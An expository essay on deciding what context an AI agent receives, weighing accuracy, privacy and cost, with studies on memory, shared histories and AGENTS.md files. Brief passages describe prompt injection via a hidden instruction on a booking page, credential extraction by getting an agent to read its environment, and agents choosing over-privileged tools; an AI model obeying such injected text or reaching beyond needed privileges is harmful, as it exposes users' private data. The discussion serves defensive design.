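# Who decides what an AI agent needs to know before it starts a task

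## What context is and what least privilege means for it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The tools may be a calendar, a mailbox, a web browser or a program that edits files. At each step, the model has only what it learned in training and one body of text, called the context. The context contains its instructions, descriptions of its tools, the history of the task so far and any files or records it has received. Context provisioning means deciding what goes into that text, before or during the task.

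Someone or something always decides what an agent needs to know before it starts a task, if only by default. An agent with too little information may do the task wrongly or not at all, while one with too much may lose track of what matters, pass private facts to strangers, or cost more to run. Engineers, security researchers and privacy scholars have written about the problem, mostly in their own terms, and they disagree about who should decide.

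### How a harness assembles the context

The harness is the software around the model. It gathers the context, sends it to the model, runs any tool call the model returns, and adds the result to the context for the next step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness solely as a system outside the model that aims to supply, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A working harness has to approximate this aim before it is clear what will be useful.

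Suppose an assistant holds 26 facts about its user. The list follows one from a privacy experiment in *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). It includes the user's name, age, phone number, home address, Social Security and driver's license numbers, allergies, medications, mental health, family medical history, religious beliefs, relationship status, pets, and favorite films and food. The user asks the assistant to book an appointment with their doctor for next week.

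Most of the context exists before that sentence arrives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model base instructions and tool definitions. It then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the developer, others that it collects for the user from several places, and a note about the local environment, such as the current folder. The user's request comes last.

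In a personal assistant, the 26 facts would most likely enter through memory, the store that persists between sessions. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that builds its opening instructions from modules filled at initialization. One module is memory, and the others cover the agent's identity, guidance on tools, the runtime environment, behavioral rules and specialized skills. Unless something filters the memory module, all 26 facts go in, whether the user wants to find a doctor or choose a film.

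The model now replies with a tool call, perhaps a request to read the calendar. The harness runs it, appends the free slots to the text and submits the whole text again. It then does the same with the search for the clinic's booking page, the page itself and a form. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the harness reassembles the full context on every call, including tool definitions that have not changed and old results that no later step will use. Once the user's religion is in the context, it is part of the model's input at every step of booking the appointment. A typical harness compacts the text, replacing the history with a shorter version, only when it nears the limit of what the model can take. Provisioning is therefore a repeated decision, although the choice made at the start tends to persist.

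### Three older ideas about giving out no more than necessary

The principle of least privilege comes from computer security. It is one of eight design principles for computers that many people share, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes suspected misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need to be audited.

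The principle of least privilege has covered information from the beginning, though people usually read it as a rule about permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example, and their glossary defines access as the ability to use information stored in a computer. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this broader reading to agents. In its design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, while a short-lived agent that exists for a single task receives only the information and privileges the task requires.

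The jobs we give programs have changed since 1975. A conventional program does a fixed set of things, so its developer can work out beforehand what it should be able to reach, but an agent doesn't get its task until a user describes it in a sentence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges, but its context now contains text from the page, which strangers may have written. Wiping the context and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

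More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Its companion report on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles. The principle limits an agent's capabilities to the minimum for its current task and context, with a scope that adjusts as the task evolves. This broad agreement on the principle leaves open how to find the minimum.

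Data minimization is the corresponding rule in data protection law. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. The last phrase gets most of the attention, but "adequate" means the data must also be sufficient. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to work out the minimum they need and hold no more, and also reminds them that people have a right to complete data that is too incomplete for its purpose. An assistant that withheld the user's phone number from a booking form that required it would fail the adequacy test.

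Which information the agent needs also depends on how broadly one states the purpose. The user's medications are unnecessary for reserving a slot, but they may be the most relevant of the 26 items for preparing for a visit to the doctor. It isn't clear from the user's sentence which purpose was meant.

Contextual integrity, a theory associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy means information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose too much through their tool calls, lists what defines a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. Whether a fact is private depends on the flow. A postal address is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when asking for product support. A list of the user's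 medications can go to the doctor's office but should not go to a restaurant.

An agent's use of personal data involves at least two flows to judge. A fact passes from the user's records into the context, and it may later pass from the context to a clinic, a website or another program. *The Claws in Plain Sight* firmly distinguishes permission for an agent to see something from permission to pass it on. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. If anyone could reliably confine an agent, privacy would be a much weaker reason to keep facts out of its context. Most of the case for withholding facts at the start rests on doubt that anyone can.

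### What an agent knows and what it may do

Limiting what an assistant knows is different from limiting what it can do. An assistant that can read all 26 facts but has no tool for sending anything to anyone can do little with them beyond writing an odd reply to its own user. An assistant that knows only a name and a phone number but can make bookings, cancel them and pay deposits has almost nothing to leak, but it can still cancel the wrong appointment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends keeping two separate maps of any such system, one showing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other showing where each piece of content came from and where it may go.

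The two kinds of limit overlap once the agent can fetch data. Surapani and colleagues count reading as an action that needs authorization, just as writing and sending do, and the example shows why. Suppose the harness leaves all 26 facts out of the opening text but gives the assistant a tool that looks up any of them. The assistant can then get the Social Security number with one call. Leaving the number out saves some space and makes an accidental mention less likely, but only the lookup tool's permissions limit what the assistant can know.

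A tool description is information in the agent's context, but it also shows the model something it can do. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) therefore treats the set of tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues for showing high-risk tools only when the task requires them and the agent has authorization.

Information can also steer what the agent does. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) observe in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that user requests, documents, tool results and memories all enter one channel with equal influence over the agent's plans, although they deserve very different levels of trust. If the clinic's booking page contains a hidden instruction for visiting agents to submit the patient's full profile, the assistant may comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They therefore care about both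 what the agent holds, which an attacker can extract, and what it reads, which an attacker can use to manipulate it.

We also can't assume that an agent given a choice will take the smaller option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents picked a tool with more privilege than the job required in over 30 percent of cases. The tests covered tools, not personal facts, so they are only indirect evidence of what an agent would choose to read.

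### Accuracy, privacy and cost

There are three reasons to keep something out of an agent's context, and they do not always favor the same selection.

One reason to limit an agent's context is accuracy. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares a model to a person with limited working memory. In these models' architecture, every token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and the guide argues that this stretches a model's attention as the text grows. It recommends finding the smallest set of informative tokens that makes a good outcome likely. That set need not be short, because an agent still needs enough information at the start to behave as intended. Material that does not help with the task is called a distractor. A distractor that resembles useful material, such as last year's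 email about a dentist's appointment, is called a hard negative.

The second reason is privacy and security. An agent cannot reveal a fact it never had, even if it is careless or someone clever tries to extract it. The length of an item hardly matters for this risk. A Social Security number has only nine digits and takes up almost none of the agent's attention, but it is among the most damaging of the 26 facts to leak.

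Third, extra context adds cost. If the 26 facts take up 300 tokens and the booking takes 40 steps, the model processes 12,000 tokens of profile to make one appointment. Bolin concedes that the total amount of text sent in a conversation grows with the square of its length. Providers reduce the cost with caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as the new text begins with exactly the same words as the old. If the harness changes the list of tools partway through, the text no longer matches and the model must process it again. A harness designed to save money will therefore tend to leave a tool in place after its last use, when a security engineer would want it removed.

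The film preferences show the same divergence, but less sharply. They are harmless to disclose, so privacy gives little reason to remove them, while accuracy and cost each give a small one. The user's mental health history is a harder case. Privacy weighs heavily against including it, but without it the assistant may not know to ask for a longer appointment.

### Two errors and a rule for weighing them

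The context selected for an agent can include something the task does not need (over-provision) or leave out something it does (under-provision). Making the filter stricter or looser to reduce one of these errors tends to increase the other.

A simple rule, offered purely as an illustration, puts the two on one scale. Let p be the chance that the task needs a given item, L the loss if the item is missing when the task needs it, and h the harm of carrying it when the task does not. Leaving the item out costs p × L on average, and putting it in costs (1 − p) × h. So include the item when

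p × L > (1 − p) × h

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5 percent chance (p = 0.05) that the clinic will want the user's list of medications before confirming a slot. If it does and the assistant doesn't have the list, the booking fails, a loss of L = 100. If the assistant carries the list needlessly, the harm is h = 2. The expected loss from leaving the list out is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the expected harm from including it is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the assistant should have the list. With these values of L and h, anything with more than about a 2 percent chance of mattering is worth including.

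Now suppose the assistant can ask for the list during the task if the clinic wants it. A request during the task for information withheld at the start is an escalation. If the interruption and delay count as a harm of 3, a missing list does 3 units of harm instead of 100. The left side falls to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so the list is left out. An item would need a 40 percent chance of mattering to be included at the start.

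That result assumes that the assistant notices the gap. If it notices only half the time, and otherwise carries on and loses the booking, the average loss is 51.5, the left side is about 2.6, and the list should be included. With these numbers, withholding the list is the better choice only if the assistant notices at least 64 percent of the time. The answer is also sensitive to h. Raising h from 2 to 6 makes the right side 5.7, which is enough to keep the list out even when the assistant cannot ask.

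The rule leaves out a lot. It considers items one at a time, although losing a name, an address and a diagnosis together is worse than losing the three separately. It counts harm only when an item proves unnecessary, but a thief can use a Social Security number whether or not the clinic needed it. Someone also has to supply the numbers it uses.

Disputes over context provisioning are largely about the sizes of h, p and L. Someone who thinks good models ignore irrelevant text and trusts everyone the agent deals with will set h close to zero, while someone who expects hostile web pages will set it high for anything sensitive. People also disagree about whether anyone can estimate p before the work begins, and about how much the agent can reduce L by asking or looking things up later.

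There are four options for who decides what the agent receives. If nobody decides, the agent receives everything available and has to disregard what it does not need. The user can choose which files, accounts and memories the agent sees. A separate model or program, called a minimizer, can read the request and pass on only those of the 26 facts that seem relevant. Or the agent can decide for itself, starting with little and fetching each item when a step requires it, which Anthropic and others call "just in time".

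## The case for giving the agent everything

The simplest policy is to give the agent everything. The assistant that books the doctor's appointment gets all 26 facts about its user, along with whatever mail, files and tools the user has connected, and the model works out what is relevant. The main argument for this policy is accuracy. Anyone who filters before the work starts has less information about the task than the agent will have halfway through it, and a filter's mistakes are harder to notice than the agent's.

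### Needs that appear during the work

A typical task for Manus, a general-purpose agent, takes around 50 tool calls. Drawing on the experience of building Manus, Ji (2025) argues in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that nobody can reliably predict which observation will become critical ten steps later, so any irreversible compression of the history is risky. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives much the same reason for keeping a complete record of each session.

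A request may not mention something the agent needs to know. *Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025), which tests how well assistants use past conversations, gives the example of a user who mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks how to relax at the weekend. A good answer avoids anything that requires walking. But the question doesn't refer to the ankle, so a filter that looks for text about weekends and relaxation would probably leave out the injury.

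The assistant would then recommend a hike, with no sign that anything was missing. An irrelevant page is at least visible, and a capable model can ignore it. People who favor full context therefore think that h, the harm of carrying needless material, is small, while L, the loss when something is missing, stays large because an agent rarely requests information without some indication that it exists.

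Ji applies this reasoning even to material that looks like clutter. Manus leaves failed actions and error messages in the context, because a model with a record of its mistakes is less likely to repeat them. Manus also avoids removing tools partway through a task, because earlier steps still refer to them. Without the definitions, the model gets confused and may invent calls. Instead, the harness blocks the model from choosing certain tools but leaves their descriptions in place.

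Neither Ji nor Anthropic concludes that everything should stay in the context all the time. Manus drops the text of a web page as long as it still has the address, and Anthropic's service stores the session log outside the context, where the agent can go back to any part of it. If needs are unpredictable, it is a mistake to throw information away for good, but that doesn't mean the model must have all of it in context at every step.

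### The optimism of 2024 and what followed

For a long time, a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, was too small for anyone to try giving an agent everything. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, date the first million-token window to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Google advertised that window as holding more than 700,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 later matched its size, and Meta's Llama 4 reached 10 million tokens.

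Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that claims that "RAG is dead" peaked at the end of 2024. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches a collection for relevant passages and adds only those to the context. Developers hoped that a large enough context window would let them stop selecting passages and leave the model to find what was relevant. The 10-million-token Llama model never caught on, and developers who filled million-token windows ran into new problems. Breunig sorts these problems into four types, first described in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025). The examples below come from both pieces.

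| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | An error gets into the context and the model keeps returning to it | Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Pokémon, spent many hours trying to bring a guard some tea that only a later remake of the game requires |
| Distraction | The context grows so long that the model relies on it and neglects its training | Well past 100,000 tokens, the Pokémon agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans |
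| Confusion | Material unrelated to the task affects the answer | A chatbot's memory mixes notes on Breunig's work with notes on a project with Breunig's son |
| Clash | Parts of the context contradict each other | Models that received a problem in installments relied on their own early wrong answers, and scores fell by 39 percent on average |

Only some of this counts against giving an agent everything. The belief about the tea seems to have come from the model's training, so filtering the opening text would not have stopped it. The clash example supports giving the agent everything at the start, because both versions of each problem contained the same information and the models did worse when part of it arrived late.

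Distraction and confusion are more serious objections, and how serious depends on the model. Breunig wrote in 2025 that large models, especially those that reason before answering, were getting better at ignoring unnecessary text, although it still caused agents to make mistakes.

### Whole histories against extracted facts

The best results for full context come from tests of memory, in which a model answers questions about a long series of past conversations. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared giving GPT-5-mini the complete history with giving it facts from a memory system. In that system, a small model extracted short facts from the history, and a search picked the 20 closest to each question.

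On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions with histories of about 100,000 tokens each, 82.4 percent of answers were correct with the full history and 49.0 percent with the extracted facts. On LoCoMo, where the histories are much shorter, the scores were 92.9 and 57.7 percent. On a third test, about users' stable habits and preferences, the gap was only 7 points. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar advantage for histories of under 150 conversations. On their harder questions, full context scored 70 to 82 percent, while a memory system of the same kind scored 30 to 45 percent.

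This advantage can disappear with a weaker model. When Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave the full LongMemEval histories to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, it scored 48.2 percent, slightly below the memory system. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same test on a small open model, Qwen3-30B. It answered 22.2 percent of questions correctly with the full history and 78.0 percent with only the ten conversation turns that best matched each question. Zhou and colleagues capped the history at 100,000 tokens, which may have cut off the start of some conversations, but that could hardly explain a 56-point gap.

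Zhou and colleagues' experiment also shows why the other two are weaker evidence against filtering than they look. The memory systems in those tests condensed the history before anyone had asked a question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's system reduced about 101,600 tokens to about 2,900 and inevitably lost details. Zhou and colleagues' best method kept every original turn and selected from them only after seeing the question. It beat all six memory systems in the study, some of which had lost the necessary information while condensing it. Much of the memory systems' poor performance therefore came from condensing in advance, and the first two experiments don't show how full context compares with a good search of the original text. None of the three tested an agent partway through a 50-step task, where there is often no single question to search with.

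Full context also costs more as the conversation continues. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate that at 100,000 tokens of history, the memory system becomes cheaper after about ten questions, even with a 90 percent discount from caching.

### Filters built for last year's model

A filter usually compensates for a weakness in a particular model, and it can remain in place after the weakness is gone. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so they added resets to the harness that cleared the context before that happened. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes from such cases that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that its designers should keep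 asking what they can now remove.

*The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* connects this to computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation beat hand-coded human knowledge. It also reports that Manus reworked its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions. If models keep improving at picking out what matters, a relevance filter may become unnecessary, as the resets did, and after that it could only remove information the agent might need.

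This is an argument from analogy. The resets dealt with one odd habit of one model, and the disappearance of that habit doesn't show that later models can ignore 100,000 tokens of other people's email. But it is a reason to retest any filter whenever the model changes.

### Teams of agents

In some harnesses, a lead agent splits a task into parts and sends each part to a subagent with a short brief. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, argued against this design from experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, the task is to build a clone of Flappy Bird. One subagent misreads its brief and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the lead agent then has to combine the two faulty parts.

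Forwarding the user's original request to both subagents only partly solves the problem. By then the lead agent has probably exchanged several messages with the user and looked things up, and any detail it picked up could change what the request means. Yan's first principle is therefore to share full histories rather than individual messages.

Even that isn't enough if the subagents work at the same time. Neither can see what the other is doing, so the bird and the background may still come out in different styles. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. The simplest design that satisfies both principles is a single agent that works through the whole task in order and can see everything it has done. For jobs too long for one context, Yan suggested using a separate model to condense the history, but admitted that this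 was hard to get right.

Ten months later Yan revised the advice, reporting in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition now runs teams of agents successfully, as long as only one writes and the others advise. When a weaker model consults a stronger one, Cognition has the weaker model pass on its entire context, because the stronger model might not make a fully informed decision with only part of it.

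Cognition found an exception in code review, which works best when the reviewing agent has seen none of the coding agent's history. Devin's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin submits. Without the history, the reviewer has to reason backward from the code, so it questions things the coding agent took for granted, including mistakes in the user's instructions. It also has much less text to attend to. The coding agent still needs its full history afterward to judge which of the reported bugs to act on. Yan reports this from experience and gives no figures comparing reviewers with and without shared context.

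### When shared context narrows a design

*When Context Hurts* (Vigraham, 2026) measured the effect of passing one team's work to another. Each team consisted of five instances of Claude Sonnet 4. A first team solved one of ten software design tasks. A second team then attempted the same task with nothing added, with an unrelated technical document, or with one of five kinds of material from the first team. Vigraham ran each combination of task and condition 20 times. Another instance of the same model scored the second team by the share of the task's known tradeoffs that the team discussed.

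Vigraham grouped the tasks by how teams scored with nothing added. On the rate limiter, a program that caps how many requests a user can send, teams discussed 3 percent of the tradeoffs because they nearly always went straight to one standard solution. Vigraham calls this convergence. On the other nine tasks, teams discussed between 28 and 54 percent. The table shows the average percentage of tradeoffs discussed on three of the ten tasks. A Kubernetes operator is a program that manages other software across a group of servers.

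| Material added | Rate limiter | Machine learning training pipeline | Kubernetes operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 36 | 48 |
| Full transcript of the first team | 59 | 23 | 26 |
| Alternatives the first team rejected | 70 | 31 | 43 |
| List of tradeoffs | 21 | 43 | 36 |
| Design document | 19 | 29 | 33 |
| Finished code | 37 | 26 | 33 |
| Unrelated document | 39 | 44 | 47 |

The full transcript, the closest match to what Yan recommended in 2025, raised the rate limiter score by 2.71 standard deviations and lowered the Kubernetes score by 1.14. It also significantly lowered the score on four other tasks. Vigraham attributes these results to anchoring, in which outside material moves a team away from a default solution but makes a team that was already considering several options settle on the one it has just read about. The unrelated document fits this explanation, since it contained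 nothing useful but raised the rate limiter score more than tenfold.

The crossover depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter. Of the 60 comparisons with the no-context condition, 7 showed a significant improvement, and 6 of those were on that task. Another 11 showed a significant decline. Chance alone would produce about 3 significant results of either kind. Vigraham reports a correlation of −0.82 between a task's starting score and the largest improvement from any added material. Without the rate limiter, the same figures give a correlation of about −0.23, which is too weak to establish anything with nine tasks.

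In another experiment, researchers tried to create convergence by prescribing a solution in the prompt. Scores on one task, a distributed scheduler, fell from 28 to 11 percent, and extra context did not restore them. The evidence that extra context harms open-ended tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rule predicting when it will help.

Vigraham measured how widely teams explored, not how good their designs were, and accepts that context helps when an agent has to implement something already specified. Yan's Flappy Bird team had that kind of task. Its subagents needed to agree on one style, so an anchor would have helped them.

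### What full context cannot answer

These arguments are all about doing the task well, and none of them addresses the exposure of private data. A model that ignores the user's Social Security number while booking the appointment still has the number in its context, where an attacker could try to extract it with a hidden instruction on the clinic's page. Sharing full histories among agents puts the number in several contexts.

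Better models do not remove this problem, and Anthropic does not rely on them to. In an early version of its agent service, code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access tokens for outside services, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain them. The engineers fixed this by making the tokens unreachable from where the code runs. For many outside tools, a proxy now fetches the token from a vault and makes the call, and the harness never handles the token. Narrowing what each token allowed would have meant assuming that Claude could do little with a limited token, and Claude was getting more capable.

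A harness could likewise enter the Social Security number into a form without showing it to the model. Someone would still have to decide which of the 26 facts belong in the vault, and that is a form of filtering.

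## The case for letting the user choose

The user is an obvious candidate to decide which of the 26 facts the assistant may see. The user knows the reason for the appointment, owns the facts and has to live with any mistake. This argument depends on purposes and preferences that only the user can supply, so it doesn't require users to know much about language models.

The purpose of the appointment was unclear from the booking request, but the user knows it. They can attach the list of medications if the visit is about side effects and leave it out otherwise.

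Companies, by contrast, have reasons to define their purposes for using data broadly. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) observes that they tend to do so, for example with "improving services". The paper proposes tying data minimization to the task the user has authorized and allowing exceptions only with the user's informed consent.

People differ in what they want to share with an AI, even when the task is the same. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, watched people edit a request for a thank-you letter to a therapist before sending it to ChatGPT. One was comfortable hiding some of the health details, while another worried that hiding them would make the reply too generic. A single rule about health information would have suited only one of them.

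If the user chooses at the start what data an agent gets, others can hold a person responsible for at least that decision. This matters because a mailbox is full of other people's information, and a therapist who connects one to an agent has duties to patients that the agent does not have. Kochar and colleagues note that when one agent passes work to another, the user may know only the first agent, and later agents may not know who the user is.

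### What users can already choose

The simplest way to choose is to attach a file to a request. Users can also decide which connectors to enable. A connector links an assistant to an outside account, such as a calendar or mailbox. The doctor's appointment needs the calendar but probably not the mailbox. Privacy settings apply more widely. Users can, for example, turn off memory or require approval before the agent acts.

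In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues collected the public documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies and listed the controls it describes. The totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
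| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Choose which connectors and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
| Filter or mask sensitive data | 7 of 30 |

Most of these controls are coarse. Turning off memory for the booking would remove the user's phone number along with their religion. Masking can hide single facts, but few products offer it. Users also may not know how their controls are set to begin with, since companies document the default for only 40 percent of settings. Kochar and colleagues audited what companies have written down and did not test whether the controls work.

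Software developers often go further and give the agent a file, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They put it in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and the harness loads it into the context at the start of each session. The file typically describes the project's structure, its tools, how to run its tests and any conventions the code should follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Some developers have a model generate the file with a built-in command instead of writing it themselves.

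### Testing AGENTS.md

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents complete real programming tasks. Existing tests drew on popular repositories that had no such files, so the researchers built 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had provided them. They also used the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an established test based on 11 popular repositories.

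Four agents attempted every task both without a file and with one that a model had generated using the agent's recommended command. For the 138 new tasks, they also attempted them with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed all the task's tests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | File | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
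|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 new tasks | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| 138 new tasks | Model-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| 138 new tasks | Developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Model-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |

Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 percentage points on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). Model-written files lowered it by about 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, neither significantly (p = 0.37 and 0.87). Success was about 4 points higher with developer-written files than with model-written ones (p = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made.

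The increase in cost is much more certain. Model-written files raised the cost per task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks, and developer-written files raised it by about 19 percent. Agents also took two to four more steps on average.

### Which contents helped

Eight of the 12 developer-written files include an overview of the codebase, which should help an agent find the right place to work. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it opened or edited a file that the real fix changed. Context files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps with a context file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its context.

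The files failed even though the agents followed their instructions. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. With a developer-written file, GPT-5.2 generated 20 percent more reasoning text on the new tasks.

Much of the content in the model-written files was probably redundant, because an agent can find most of it for itself in a well-documented project. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran three of the agents, model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. Model-written summaries seem to help when a project has no other documentation.

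The researchers recommend omitting model-written files for now and limiting human-written files to instructions that the agent needs and the existing documentation lacks, such as an unusual convention. This supports a narrow form of user choice, in which the person adds what only they know. The evidence is indirect because the developers' files had no common set of sections to compare, so the experiment could not identify which contents helped. In a separate test on GPT-5.2, removing the sections on testing, tooling or structure from model-written files did not significantly affect success. Removing the testing section did lower the average cost per task from 47 to 37 cents on the new set.

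All the repositories use Python, which models know well from training. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so a file that made an agent follow the team's style would have earned no credit. For the 138 new tasks, an agent had first rewritten each request as a detailed specification. Real requests are often vaguer, and a developer's file might help more with those.

### A smaller test with newer models

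*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.5. Claude Code was given 15 tasks and Codex 17, drawn from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times with no file, three times with the developers' file in its context, and three times with a set of topic pages that it could choose to open. Claude Code passed 53, 56 and 56 percent of attempts under these three conditions, and Codex passed 59, 57 and 53 percent. None of the differences was significant.

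Khatri then looked at four near-misses, where the agent's code failed only a few tests. In one, the task was to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but implemented the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, and that no fact about the repository would have prevented the failures. Both agents retried two of the near-misses under all three conditions, and the developers' file never turned a failure into a pass.

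The token example could support a different reading, since whoever requested the change presumably knew the refresh had to come first, and one sentence from them might have been enough. A general guide to the repository is unlikely to contain that sentence. Khatri leaves open whether a note written for the specific task would help.

The lack of a measurable benefit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the experiment was small. Khatri's simulations show that with 17 tasks, even a true effect of 30 points would reach significance only 57 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri puts the effect below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but calls these bounds descriptive. The experiment could not reliably detect a gain of 2.4 points, like the one Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The two studies also share at least one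 repository, opshin, so they are not fully independent.

Opshin's file did change how Claude Code worked. It includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt and took 2,689 seconds on average. With the file in its context, it ran the suite 2.44 times and took 2,066 seconds. There were only five opshin tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But developers learn this sort of fact by waiting for the tests to finish, and an agent that isn't told would have to learn it the same way.

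Both experiments tested files that developers had prepared for every future task. The case for user choice is stronger when a person chooses what to attach for the task at hand, which neither experiment tested.

### How well people judge what a task needs

The main objection is that people don't make this choice very well. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data to complete a task. Five questions included data the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

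Nobody made the right choice on every item, and only 18.7 percent of people were right on at least 90 percent of them. About 97 percent shared at least one unnecessary item and 91 percent withheld at least one necessary item, but oversharing was much more common overall. People refused to share 62.5 percent of the items they recognized as unnecessary, but shared about 78 percent of the unnecessary items they wrongly believed the task needed.

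These figures probably overstate the harm. People overshared dull items most often, giving the name of an online workspace unnecessarily in 89 percent of cases, and were much more careful with sensitive ones. They withheld a Social Security number 46 percent of the time when the task required it. Wu and colleagues count that as an error because they define need by the data each tool requires. But some of those people may have preferred to go without the service.

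People may be less careful when they approve someone else's selection than when they make their own. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave 300 people a message or post to write, such as a reply to a mother asking about work. Each person wrote a draft, then compared it with an agent's draft. The researchers had deliberately picked agent drafts that leaked sensitive information, and they didn't mention privacy until after the comparison.

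The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7 percent in people's own drafts, but 48 percent of people preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. If people had sent the drafts they preferred, the rate would have risen to 38.4 percent, or to 55.0 percent if everyone who liked both had sent the agent's. Many people judged the drafts on tone or wording and showed no sign of noticing the leak. The experiment only covered what an agent sends, but approving an agent's access to a mailbox requires the same kind of attention, and approval is among the most common controls in Kochar and colleagues' audit.

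Users who withhold a fact can also reveal it through other things they write. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people short texts from which a model could infer one personal attribute, such as age, location or occupation. People recognized the attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent.

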